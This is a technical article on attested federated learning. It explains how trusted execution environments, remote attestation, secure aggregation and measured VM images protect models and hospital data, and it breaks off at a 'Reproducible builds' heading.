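# Attested federated learning: how model owners and data owners check that only approved code runs

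## Who the parties are and what attestation can show them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each party trains a copy of the model where its data is stored and sends back only the changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, because phones hold messages and photographs that are good training material but too private to upload. Hospitals and banks have since adopted the method for records they cannot share.

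Attested federated learning adds a check called remote attestation. Before one party sends a model, a key or private data to a machine that someone else controls, it requires hardware-signed evidence of the software that machine has loaded.

Suppose a company, the model owner, has built a neural network that predicts which heart-failure patients will soon return to hospital. It wants to train the network further on the records of three hospitals, A, B and C, which are the data owners. Each hospital has one training machine, called its site. A fourth machine, the aggregator, runs in a commercial cloud and combines the results. The company does not want a hospital to take its network, and the hospitals do not want their patients' records to reach the company, the cloud provider or one another.

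### One round of training

A round starts when the aggregator sends the sites the current model, a long list of numbers called weights. Each site runs the model on a small batch of its own records, measures the error and computes the gradient, the direction to move each weight to reduce the error. It shifts the weights a little in that direction and takes the next batch. When it finishes, it returns the new weights, or their difference from the old ones, as its update. The aggregator averages the updates into a new shared model, and the next round begins.

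The averaging rule of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging, gives each site a say in proportion to its number of records:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the weights that site $k$ returns in round $t$, $n_k$ for the number of training records at that site, and $n$ for the total over all $K$ sites.

For example, a round might include only two hospitals, A with 300 records and B with 100. If one weight starts at 0.40, training at A might raise it to 0.60 and training at B might lower it to 0.20. The new shared value would then be (300/400 × 0.60) + (100/400 × 0.20) = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50. The aggregator does the same calculation for every other weight, and there may be millions of them.

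Hospital B can also calculate A's update from the result. It knows its own update, 0.20, and the record counts, so it subtracts 0.05 from 0.50 and divides by 0.75 to get exactly 0.60. Once hospital C joins the round, B can recover only a weighted average of the other two updates. The aggregator, though, receives each update separately, however many sites take part.

A hospital that goes through its 300 records five times in batches of ten takes 150 training steps before it reports back. McMahan and colleagues let the sites do this much work alone because communication was their bottleneck, and their method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised gradient descent. To test whether averaging separately trained networks works, they used pairs of networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on a different 600 images. The average was bad when the two networks had started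 from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every round of federated averaging begins from a shared model.

### What each party could do to the others

The hospitals' most direct worry is the model owner's code, because they run it on patient records but didn't write it. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning*, a 2024 paper, shows how a malicious server can alter the training code to reconstruct the participants' data. A hospital's firewall won't catch records that leave inside an ordinary-looking update.

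An honest model owner may also ship such code, because it rarely builds all of its own software. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents GradLock, an attack that hides in third-party training code and writes training samples into the model's weights. The samples could still be recovered after quantisation and pruning, two common ways of compressing a model. In a small deployment study, most participants failed to notice or question the malicious training pipeline. The software's builder is therefore a separate party, even though it never touches the hospitals' machines.

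The model owner faces risks from the hospitals. A hospital that receives the network can copy or alter it, and NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI*, the documentation for a federated-learning toolkit, puts theft and tampering first among model owners' concerns. A hospital can also corrupt the training. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which a participant trains on false records, from model poisoning, in which someone alters the update itself. Either one also harms the other two hospitals, because they depend on the same model.

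The operator of the aggregator sees the updates, and researchers disagree about how much it can learn from them. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild training images from the updates of modern vision networks. They concluded that a server that follows the protocol and only observes the updates is unlikely to succeed, even when the batch holds one image. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, however, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) found that a purely passive observer recovered 94–100% of image batches of up to 128.

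Much of the gap is explained by differences between the networks. The 2026 attack needs a first layer in which every input feeds every neuron, and it works from a single gradient, not from weights updated over 150 local steps. Valadi and colleagues also exclude attackers who already know what typical data look like. The image results are little reassurance for hospitals, because networks for tables of patient data commonly begin with this kind of fully connected layer, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also recovered a complete batch of 64 table rows.

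Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model of readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could extract, and the project did not get an extension. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that someone has assessed the specific risks.

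An aggregator's operator can alter the computation as well as see the data. Google has trained over thirty language models for its Gboard keyboard with differential privacy, which adds noise to put a numerical limit on what the result can reveal about one contributor. According to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), that guarantee assumes that the server honestly adds the noise, and federated-learning systems have given users and auditors little means of checking. Daly and colleagues, who work at Google, aim for the software on participants' devices and on the server to verify each other by remote attestation.

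The remaining party is the host administrator, who controls the physical machine on which someone else's software runs. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes how a malicious administrator can change a program before it starts and read or write its memory while it runs. The hospitals have to worry about the cloud provider's staff, who administer the aggregator's machine, and the model owner has to worry about each hospital's staff, who administer the machine at their site.

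### Trusted execution environments

Encryption on disk and on the network does not stop an administrator from reading data, because an ordinary processor keeps data in readable form in memory while it works on them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE as an environment in which unauthorised parties cannot view or change data in use, or change the running code. These parties may include the operating system, the administrators and even the owner of the hardware.

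The processor does this largely by encrypting memory. It decrypts data arriving from the memory chips with a key specific to the protected program, works on them inside the TEE, and encrypts them again before sending them back. Older designs such as Intel SGX protect one process, while AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX protect an entire virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system. Developers can move existing training code into such a confidential virtual machine without rewriting it.

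ANSSI points out that the processor needs the initial program in unencrypted form to start it, so the host can read anything included in that program. The model owner must therefore send the secret network later, in encrypted form, and must first know which program will receive it.

Hospital A also needs evidence about the code running on a machine in its own server room. NVIDIA disables logins and restricts network ports on the confidential virtual machines at the sites so that hospital staff cannot get at the model. The same restrictions keep staff from watching what the model owner's code does with the hospital's records.

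### How remote attestation works

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for such checks. It is RFC 9334 of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The attester is the machine being checked. The verifier examines the evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's verdict to decide whether to hand something over.

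Say the model owner wants to know what software hospital A's machine has loaded. As the TEE starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the software inside it. This hash, called the measurement, is a short number of fixed length that changes unpredictably if a single bit of the software changes, and nobody can feasibly construct a different program with the same hash. Larger systems start in stages, and each stage measures the next before handing over control. Permanent code measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can then measure the application.

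The hardware then puts the measurement into a report with the processor's firmware version and other configuration details, and signs the report with a key that the chip protects. This signed report is the attestation evidence.

A signature alone does not show that a report is current. Hospital A's administrator could save a good report on Monday, load altered software on Tuesday and send Monday's report again. To prevent this replay, the verifier first sends a nonce, an unpredictable number it has never used before, and the report must include it. A matching nonce shows that the hardware signed the report after the verifier issued the number. It does not show when the hardware took the measurement, which may have been at start-up weeks earlier. Birkholz and colleagues also allow for signed timestamps, but note that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own.

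The verifier also has to know that the signing key belongs to a real chip and not to a program that imitates one. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* describes how to check this for AMD processors. The customer requests a report with random data in it and downloads from AMD the certificate for the signing key, which is unique to that chip. AMD signs this certificate with an intermediate key, signs the intermediate key's certificate with its root key, and signs the root key's certificate with the root key itself. The verifier accepts the root key only because the verifier's owner has decided to trust AMD. The chip's certificate also encodes the security patch levels of its firmware, as the IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* page explains, so a verifier can reject a genuine chip whose firmware is out of date.

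Finally, the verifier compares the measurement in the report with the reference value, which is the measurement that the approved software should produce and which somebody has computed in advance. In *Private Computation Space* (2026), a federated-learning system for agriculture, the reference value is the hash of an open-source program. The system uses TEEs instead of multi-party computation, a cryptographic way of computing jointly on hidden inputs, because of the computing power that multi-party computation requires.

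The roles shift with the direction of the check:

| RATS role | The model owner checks hospital A's machine | Hospital A checks the aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The TEE at hospital A | The TEE in the cloud |
| Relying party | The model owner, before it releases the network | Hospital A, before it sends an update |
| Verifier | A service that the model owner trusts | A service that hospital A trusts |
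| Endorser, who vouches for the hardware | The chip maker | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | The builder of the training software | The builder of the aggregation software |

One organisation may fill several roles, and the model owner could well run its own verifier. Evidence can take two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed verdict and presents that to the relying party. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to the verifier. Either way, the check has to come before anyone sends anything valuable. In *Elevating Security with Arm CCA*, Garcia-Tobin and Knight expect reporting and verification to take a few milliseconds. They also describe a key management service that lets a program decrypt its data only after the evidence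 has passed the check.

### What a passed check proves

A passed check proves that a key certified for a genuine chip signed a report about a TEE on that chip after the verifier issued its nonce. It also proves that the TEE had loaded software with the approved hash, on the stated firmware and in the stated configuration. Hospital A can therefore rule out a late change to the training code by the model owner. If the measurement covers the aggregation program, the hospital can also rule out that the cloud provider swapped that program for one that stores individual updates.

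Attestation does not prove that the code is good. If GradLock was in the training software when the hospitals approved it, the hashes match and the check passes. It also does not prove that the data are honest, because a hospital can feed invented patients to genuine software. According to the European Union paper, nobody in a federation can compare the sites' raw records to catch this. An attested aggregator may still let its operator choose who takes part in a round. An operator who runs the same round with and without hospital C can subtract one result from the other to obtain C's update. *DIST-FL* (2026) adds unbiased participant selection and protection against repeated aggregation to TEE-based servers. Attestation also assumes that the chip has not been compromised, but chip makers do not promise protection against physical attacks. ANSSI advises anyone who fears a targeted attack by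 a cloud provider to choose a provider they trust or run their own physically protected hardware.

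## Choosing which machines have to be attested

Attestation requires a TEE and approved software on every machine it covers. This takes money and staff time at every site, so a federation should first decide which machines need it. For the company and the three hospitals, the choice depends mostly on whether the hospitals may see the network and whether their records may leave the premises.

### Three arrangements

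The simplest arrangement is to attest only the aggregator. The hospitals train on ordinary machines, and each of them checks the aggregator's evidence before it sends an update. If the approved program releases only the average, neither the cloud provider nor the company can read one hospital's update. The hospitals also keep control of the machines that hold patient records, so their staff can inspect the training code, watch its network traffic and stop it. But each hospital receives the model in readable form, and an administrator there can copy it, or skip the training and send back invented weights.

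A company that wants to hide its model from the hospitals has to attest their machines as well as the aggregator, and send the model only to the hospitals' confidential virtual machines. Hospital A then supplies the hardware and the records but can't look inside the virtual machine, so it has to examine the training code before approving it. Hospitals B and C also benefit, because they learn that A ran the agreed code. The aggregator needs a TEE too, since it handles the same model and every hospital's updates.

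The hospitals could also encrypt their records and send them to attested servers, which decrypt them and train the network on them. The network never goes to a hospital, and the hospitals need no special hardware. Google's server-side system for data from phones works in a similar way. The drawback is that someone who broke into the TEE could get the patient records of all three hospitals at once. Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues object in *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning* that this kind of central training puts significant trust in TEEs in a remote and possibly hostile environment.

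| Who needs protection, and from what | Only the aggregator attested | Aggregator and sites attested | Encrypted records sent to attested servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital, from a cloud provider or company that wants to read its update | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hospital, from training code that copies out records | The hospital must inspect and monitor the code itself | Only approved code runs, but the hospital can't watch it | Only approved code runs, but on someone else's machine |
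| A hospital, from an attacker who breaks the TEE in the cloud | The attacker gets updates | The attacker gets updates | The attacker gets records |
| The company, from a hospital that copies the network | No | Yes | Yes |
| The company and the other hospitals, from a site that alters the training code | No | Yes | Yes |
| The company and the other hospitals, from false records | No | No | No |

### How the designs developed

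Intel and the University of Pennsylvania designed OpenFL, an open-source toolkit, with TEEs at the sites in mind. Its first users were hospitals training a model to outline brain tumours. In *OpenFL*, Reina, Gruzdev and colleagues (2021) wanted a TEE to stop people copying the model out of memory or altering the code's behaviour, and to give a remote party evidence of which software had started. All parties agreed on the training plan beforehand, and the code could run unmodified in Intel's SGX enclaves. But Reina and colleagues defined the aggregator as a machine that every site trusts, and connections relied on certificates, which identify an organisation but not the software it runs.

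Parvanov and Shah, writing for Intel, later described how to put the aggregator in an enclave too. The verifier is an online Intel service, Tiber Trust Authority, which issues a signed token to each machine that passes. The participants still have to share these tokens and re-check them regularly, partly by hand. They also depend on Intel both to make the chip and to run the verifier.

*SecFL* (Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) has a program called the Security Policy Manager do the checking. The hospitals would agree on which code and input data each machine may use. Each hospital attests the manager and then uploads its policy. The manager attests every site and the aggregator, and gives them decryption keys only if they match the policy. Without the manager, hospital A would have to check the aggregator and two other sites itself. Because the manager also runs in an enclave, a cloud provider can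 host it without seeing the keys. The hospitals must still trust the manager's code, and a flaw there could expose everyone's secrets. SecFL was a demonstration, and the paper gives no performance figures.

Meta's Papaya, which trains on phones, didn't try to hide the model from the phones' owners and attested only a small part of the aggregator. Huba, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Papaya* that moving 1,000 updates of 20 megabytes each into an enclave would take about 6.5 seconds. To avoid that transfer, each phone adds a mask (a list of random numbers as long as the update) to its update and sends the result to an ordinary server. The enclave receives only a 16-byte seed, from which it can regenerate the mask.

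Suppose three phones have to report the numbers 5, 2 and 8, and all sums wrap round at 100. The phones add masks of 61, 97 and 40 to their numbers and send 66, 99 and 48. The server adds these to get 13, and the enclave adds the masks to get 98. The server then subtracts 98 from 13 to get −85, which wraps round to 15, the correct total.

The enclave releases the sum of the masks only once, after a minimum number of phones have reported. Each phone compares the hash of the enclave's program with the hash published alongside the source code, and checks the enclave's settings, including that minimum.

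Phone owners still have to trust the server to add up the updates and build the new model correctly, because their phones get no evidence that it does either. Dishonest phones also count toward the minimum. If the minimum were 100 and the server's operator controlled 99 of the phones, the operator could subtract those 99 updates from the total to find the last one. Huba and colleagues left differential privacy to future work.

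Guo and colleagues, writing in *ACM Queue* in 2024, put all training and aggregation in TEEs and had each site and the aggregator check each other's evidence whenever they connected. They also added commitments. Before training, a hospital's software hashes every block of its dataset, then hashes those hashes together until a single root hash remains. The hospital shares this root, combined with a random number, without revealing any records. The evidence from its machine includes the root, and the TEE checks each block against it when reading the data. The company can also commit to the starting network and the job's settings.

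A hospital can still commit to false records, but the commitment stops it from changing them during training. A saboteur therefore has to prepare an attack that works whatever data the others hold. In a first test on a simple image task, the TEEs and the block checks together cut training throughput by 5 percent. The checks alone slowed sequential reading by up to 40 percent, but most training spends far more time on computation than on reading. The participants still have to trust the hardware and judge the code for themselves. *ExclaveFL* (2024), the first version of a system called VerifiableFL, adds signed records of the individual training tasks.

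### NVIDIA's two options

NVIDIA's FLARE toolkit offers an on-premises option for valuable models and an Azure option for secure aggregation among partners who trust one another.

With the on-premises option, the aggregator and the sites run locked-down confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI Deployment Guide* lists a confidential H100 or Blackwell graphics processor as optional. The design protects the model from the hospital and leaves the disk that holds the hospital's data unencrypted. According to NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*, the design assumes full trust in the person who builds the machine image and in the service that holds the keys. The hospitals may not want to fully trust the builder if that person works for the company.

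The Azure option suits partners who can share their training code and network design but want to keep their updates private. NVIDIA's *Confidential Azure Container Instances Deployment Guide* puts the aggregator in a container in Microsoft's cloud, with logins disabled and the container images checked before launch. The sites get less protection. In NVIDIA's *Azure Confidential Virtual Machine Deployment Guide*, the user creates a confidential virtual machine with an ordinary administrator's password, and anyone with that password can access the model. The user installs FLARE after the machine has started, so the start-up measurement does not cover it.

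NVIDIA still labels its confidential federated learning a technical preview, and users have to ask its team for the scripts that build the on-premises image. The on-premises option supports only AMD processors so far. NVIDIA plans to add Intel TDX support in version 2.9.1, targeted for the last quarter of 2026. FLARE's confidential option supports only one cloud, Azure.

A federation can also mix the two options by locking down some sites and not others, provided the company is willing to let the unlocked sites see its model. Every site receives the same weights, so a single hospital with an administrator's password can expose them.

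### An attested aggregator on real farms

*Private Computation Space*, the farm-data system published in September 2026, attests only the aggregator. The farms train on Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers without a TEE, and the aggregator runs in a confidential virtual machine in a public cloud. A model developer submits a request specifying the model, the averaging method and the amount of privacy noise. Each farm's software checks the aggregator's evidence and can refuse a request that breaks the farm's own rules. If the software accepts, it trains the model locally and uploads the new weights. The aggregator averages the farms' weights and adds the noise inside the TEE before releasing the result.

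The team ran the system for six months at three sites in New York, where a model picks out the leaves of plants that change colour when they lack nitrogen. They also ran it for ten months with ten Californian weather stations to predict how much water soil and plants would lose the next day. The Californian data were already public, so that deployment tested how well the system ran more than how well it protected privacy.

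The plant score is the overlap between predicted and true leaf outlines, where 1 is perfect. The station score is the share of the variation in water loss that the model explained. The noise settings, 10 for the plants and 10.49 for the stations, are values of epsilon, the privacy limit, and a smaller value means stronger privacy.

| Training method | Plants | Weather stations |
|---|---|---|
| All data in one place | 0.86 | 0.89 |
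| Federated, no noise | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Federated, noise added in the TEE | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Best single site alone | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Worst single site alone | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Federated training reduced accuracy by almost nothing, but the noise reduced it enough that the best site in each group would have done slightly better training alone. The weakest sites still gained a lot of accuracy.

The results also show why it helps to attest an aggregator that adds noise. If the farms couldn't trust the aggregator, each would have to add noise to its own weights before uploading them. When the team tried this with the plants, the score was only 0.55, even with a far weaker privacy limit (an epsilon of 100). The TEE added less than 2 percent to the time per round, partly because training on the Raspberry Pis took so long.

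The design assumes that everyone follows the protocol, so it has no defence against a farm that sends false updates. It also gives every farm the model. *Private Computation Space* says that FLARE, by contrast, requires TEE hardware at every participant. In its own description of the Azure option, NVIDIA promises attestation only of the server, although its sample configuration also puts the site in a confidential virtual machine.

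### Cryptographic alternatives

Secure aggregation can hide the updates without a TEE. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which every pair of participants shares a secret mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so all the masks cancel when the aggregator adds up the updates. The aggregator can compute the total but can't recover any individual update.

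This works badly when participants drop out. If hospital C goes offline after A has sent its masked update, the mask that A shares with C stays in the total, and the others have to send extra messages to remove it. In Papaya, up to 10 percent of phones dropped out, and in one week the Californian stations were available only 52 percent of the time. Both teams chose a TEE partly for this reason. Three hospitals with reliable connections would have much less trouble.

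Masks also don't prove that the aggregator added the updates correctly. Bottoni and colleagues therefore have each participant sign its update, using signatures that the aggregator can add together. The participants then check the combined signature against the total. For a model with a million weights, signing took 2.8 seconds per participant and checking took about 10 milliseconds, in addition to the time masking takes. The method requires rounding the numbers. Rounding to four decimal places left accuracy unchanged, but rounding to two reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 79 percent to 10 percent.

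Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A form that supports only addition is enough to average updates, but Huba and colleagues note that such schemes often turn a 32-bit number into one of 1,024 to 3,072 bits. If a phone encrypted every weight separately, a 20-megabyte update would grow to between 640 megabytes and 1.9 gigabytes. Fully homomorphic encryption supports any calculation, so in principle a hospital could train a network that it can't read. *Private Computation Space* rejected it as too demanding for complex models on farm devices, and Parvanov and Shah also call the overhead of homomorphic encryption prohibitive.

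A hospital can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update obeys a rule, such as a size limit, without revealing the update. Bottoni and colleagues describe RoFL, a system that checks masked updates this way, and warn that the proofs take considerable computing power. A size limit restricts the harm one hospital can do, but it doesn't ensure that the update came from real training. Attesting the site covers the whole training program but requires trusting the chip maker.

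Federations can combine these methods. Papaya uses both masks and an enclave, but anyone who broke its enclave would get the mask seeds and could unmask every update the server had kept. If the hospitals instead shared masks in pairs and sent their masked updates to an attested aggregator, a broken chip would expose only masked numbers, and an intact one would show that the right program had added them. But the aggregator could no longer check individual updates for signs of sabotage.

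### Deciding for the three hospitals

The company and the hospitals can settle the matter by answering four questions in order:

1. May the hospitals see the network, both during training and afterwards? If so, the sites don't need TEEs to keep it secret.
2. If not, may patient records leave the hospitals in encrypted form? If they may, the training can move to attested servers. Otherwise every site needs a TEE.
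3. Do the hospitals want to hide their individual updates? If so, they should attest the aggregator, use secure aggregation, or do both.
4. Do the participants need evidence that the others ran the agreed training code? If so, they should attest the sites even when the network is open, and consider commitments to the datasets.

Suppose first that the network is secret and the records may not leave the hospitals. All three sites and the aggregator then need TEEs, so FLARE's on-premises option or a design like that of Guo and colleagues would fit. If hospital C has no suitable machine, it can't join with an ordinary one, because its administrators could copy the network. It has to buy the hardware, get permission to send encrypted records to an attested server, or stay out. The hospitals should also insist on reviewing the training code and the image before they approve them, since they won't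 be able to log in later. The company has to plan for the finished model too, because the hospitals can copy it if they receive it as an ordinary file when training ends. It could keep the model in a TEE and let the hospitals send it queries.

Now suppose the company publishes the network. The hospitals can train on the machines they already have and attest only the aggregator, as the farms do. Secure aggregation would also hide their updates, and may be cheaper with three dependable participants. The attested aggregator is better if the hospitals want it to add privacy noise or screen the updates for sabotage. The noise matters with only three participants because A and B could pool their updates to work out C's. If the hospitals suspect one another of tampering with the training code, they need attested sites even though the network is public.

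## Building an image whose measurement covers the training code

A confidential virtual machine starts from an image, a set of files that holds the operating system, the training code and everything they depend on. The company and the hospitals approve an image by approving its measurement, so the measurement has to change whenever the training code changes. By default it doesn't, because the hardware's chain of trust typically ends at the operating system's kernel, as NVIDIA warns in its FLARE design document. The training script is a file on disk that the machine opens later, so an administrator at hospital B could edit it, restart the machine and still present evidence that matches the reference value.

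### What the chip hashes

The hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, starts a confidential machine by copying its first contents into protected memory. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the chip's firmware updates a running hash for every 4-kilobyte page that the hypervisor inserts:

$$D_i = \text{SHA-384}\big(D_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{SHA-384}(P_i) \,\|\, M_i\big)$$

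Here $D_i$ is the hash after page $i$, $P_i$ is the page's contents, $M_i$ is information such as the page's type and address, and the double bars mean joining the items together. The calculation starts from zero, and the last hash is the measurement. Each hash feeds into the next, so the measurement depends on all of these pages.

These first pages normally hold the virtual machine's firmware, OVMF, which loads the kernel. The kernel isn't in memory yet. In *Securing Linux VM boot with AMD SEV measurement*, Murik and Franke describe how a host can exploit this. The host lets the chip measure the genuine firmware, waits for the owner to approve the measurement, and then gives the firmware a malicious kernel.

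Their remedy is to put a short table of hashes into the first pages. The table covers the kernel, the initial RAM disk (a small set of files that the kernel uses before it opens any real disk) and the kernel command line, which holds the start-up options. The firmware checks each item against the table when loading it. If the host lists the hash of a malicious kernel, the table changes, which changes the measurement. If the host lists the approved hash but supplies a different kernel, the firmware refuses to load it. Replacing the firmware with a version that skips the check also changes the measurement.

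QEMU, the hypervisor that FLARE uses, has a setting for this, `kernel-hashes=on`. The first four rows below come from NVIDIA, and the last follows from NVIDIA's warning that attestation does not cover programs and data on disk.

| Component | In the measurement by default? | In the measurement with kernel-hashes on? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine's firmware | Yes | Yes |
| Kernel | No | Yes |
| Initial RAM disk | No | Yes |
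| Kernel command line | No | Yes |
| Root disk, with the training code | No | No |

Without the setting, the chain on an AMD machine ends at the firmware, before the kernel. The setting also needs a version of OVMF that checks the table. Murik adds in a patch to QEMU's documentation that this firmware must not save its own settings between boots, because the chip doesn't measure the storage that would hold them.

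### From the kernel to the training script

FLARE bridges the remaining gap with a small program called InitApp, which the builder places inside the initial RAM disk. A site then starts in this order:

1. The chip measures the firmware and the table of hashes, and the firmware checks the kernel, the initial RAM disk and the command line against the table.
2. The kernel starts InitApp before it opens the root disk.
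3. InitApp sends the chip's evidence to the verifier. If the evidence passes, a key broker sends back the key to the root disk.
4. InitApp unlocks the disk, and the operating system starts.
5. After a second check, which also covers the graphics processor if there is one, the training software starts.

InitApp has to be in the initial RAM disk because the measurement wouldn't cover it anywhere else. If it were on an ordinary disk partition, the host could replace it with a program that requests the key and keeps it.

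The builder packs the training code into a Docker image, which bundles a program with the libraries it needs. The image goes on the encrypted root disk. FLARE doesn't accept custom code at run time and loads only components on an allow-list. The list can name single components or whole packages. Naming individual components is safer, because a package name admits everything in the package.

Encryption ties the training code to the measurement only indirectly. Hospital B's administrator has the disk file but not the key, so they can't find the script or write a working replacement. But dm-crypt, the Linux tool that encrypts FLARE's root disk, doesn't by itself check that the contents are unaltered. In its usual mode, it doesn't detect when the host overwrites a block with random data or restores an older copy.

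Disk encryption can also fail completely. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) describes flaws in eight confidential computing systems that used LUKS2, a standard Linux format for encrypted disks. A header at the start of the disk describes the encryption, and the host could edit it to specify a null cipher, which leaves data unencrypted. The host could then read the secrets that the virtual machine wrote to the disk and change anything on it. All eight projects fixed the flaws before publication. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58356*, a notice about one of the flaws, explains that the disk tool cryptsetup reported no error for such disks before version 2.8.1. FLARE's key broker also hands out a LUKS key, so a builder should check which version of cryptsetup is in the image.

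A second Linux tool, dm-verity, does check the contents. The builder reduces the disk to a single root hash, much as Guo and colleagues' system does with a dataset, and stores the intermediate hashes in separate blocks. With 4-kilobyte blocks and 32-byte hashes, each block of hashes covers 128 blocks below it. A 45-gigabyte disk, the size in FLARE's example, has more than 10 million blocks but needs only four levels of hashes. Whenever the machine reads a block, dm-verity checks it against the hashes above it and does not return data that has been altered.

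The root hash still has to come from somewhere the host can't change. openinertia's *Confer Image*, a public image for running language models in TEEs, puts the root hash on the kernel command line. The chip measures the command line, so the measurement covers every file on the disk.

NVIDIA names dm-verity among FLARE's protections, but its table of disk partitions lists only dm-crypt for the root disk. Its launch example also mounts that disk as writable, although dm-verity works only on read-only data, and the example's command line includes no root hash. Anyone who deploys FLARE should check that the finished image uses dm-verity before relying on that protection.

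The image also has to stay unchanged after start-up, since someone who logged in later could change the script without affecting the measurement. FLARE bans logins through both SSH (the usual tool for remote access) and the serial console, and no user has administrator rights. Its firewall blocks incoming and outgoing traffic except on listed ports. The machine doesn't mount new disks automatically. Temporary files stay in encrypted memory, and FLARE turns off swapping, which would copy parts of memory to disk.

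### Calculating the reference value

The verifier needs the expected measurement before any site starts. VirTEE's open-source tool *sev-snp-measure* runs on an ordinary computer and does the same calculation as the chip. The user supplies the firmware, the kernel, the initial RAM disk, the exact command line, and the number and type of virtual processors. The tool's documentation gives an example with one EPYC-v4 virtual processor and the command line `console=ttyS0 loglevel=7`. The result is a 96-digit hexadecimal number beginning with 1c8bf2f3.

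The chip also hashes the initial state of the processors, so if hospital B gives its virtual machine eight processors instead of the agreed sixteen, the measurement changes even though the software is identical. Upgrading the host can also change the measurement, because Linux 6.6 changed the default processor features. InitApp prints the measurement in the boot log even when the start fails, which helps staff find the cause of a mismatch.

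If a launch script adds the current time to the command line, a machine that starts at 9:14 gets a different measurement from one that starts at 9:15, and nobody can calculate either value in advance. A random identifier generated at each start causes the same problem. If the build process instead writes a timestamp into the initial RAM disk, the tool can still predict that image's measurement, but a second build from the same source code produces a different measurement.

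An identifier causes no problem if the builder fixes it beforehand. FLARE puts a different identifier in each virtual machine's command line, so every site has its own measurement. The three hospitals and the aggregator need four reference values, even if all four machines have the same software. To confirm that A and B run the same code, someone has to recalculate both values from the same files, changing only the identifier.

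NVIDIA's list of what goes into the hash wrongly includes the launch policy and a field called report_data. In AMD's specification, these and the measurement are three separate fields in the evidence, under one signature. The chip finishes the measurement before the virtual machine runs. The software inside supplies report_data later, when it requests a report, and can use it to carry the verifier's nonce. If the nonce were part of the measurement, the measurement would change with every check and never match a reference value.

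The measurement doesn't cover the launch policy, so the verifier has to check the policy separately. One bit of the policy allows debugging, which lets the host use the chip's firmware to decrypt the virtual machine's memory. The owner of an image can also sign the expected measurement and policy in what AMD calls an identity block, and the chip's firmware checks both at launch. The host can omit this block, so the verifier must also check the evidence for the hash of the owner's key.

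### What stays outside the measurement

FLARE leaves several parts of the image unencrypted and unmeasured so that a hospital can add its records, adjust its settings and diagnose faults without a new build.

| Part | What the host can do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Site configuration | Read it, and change it before the start | Someone weakens a privacy setting or replaces a start-up script |
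| User data | Read and change them | The site trains on false records |
| Application log | Read it, even after shutdown | The training code prints weights or patient records into it |

The configuration disk needs the closest look because, in NVIDIA's example, the training container starts by running a script stored there. The script comes in a signed package and runs with the `--verify` option, but a script can't reliably check itself. An administrator who replaced it could remove the check and add a command that copies the model into the log. The federation should therefore make sure that something on the encrypted disk checks the script's signature before running it. The allow-list comes in the same package and needs the same protection.

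Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run commands when a program opens them, so if the training code accepts such files, a hospital can use its own data disk to run code inside the locked machine. A site can also read its records from a network drive, but the builder then has to open two more outgoing ports. NVIDIA's example also gives the machine permission to write to the drive, so training code could leave a copy of the weights there.

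A log at hospital B could expose the company's model to the hospital's staff, and a log on the aggregator could expose the hospitals' updates to the cloud provider. FLARE also lets the project administrator download logs, which could carry patient details out of the hospital. Model checkpoints, the copies saved during training, are safer because FLARE writes them to an encrypted workspace.

### Trusting the builder

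All of these protections depend on the person who builds the image and the machine used to build it, both of which NVIDIA's design trusts fully. A dishonest builder could leave a login open, keep a copy of the disk key or add code that copies patient records. A talk at the software conference FOSDEM (2024) pointed out that a software vendor can also supply the correct reference value for a malicious program, so the evidence would match. Someone who broke into the build machine could do the same without the builder's knowledge.

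The builder also relies on software from others. NVIDIA's *CVM Base Image and Binary Building* has the builder install Ubuntu by hand, take the firmware from an Ubuntu repository for proposed updates, and compile two tools from fixed versions of their source code. An older NVIDIA guide had builders get a ready-made base image from the FLARE team. NVIDIA's sample instructions for the training container specify a general Python release and a range of FLARE versions, so a later build from the same instructions may contain different code.

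#### Reproducible builds

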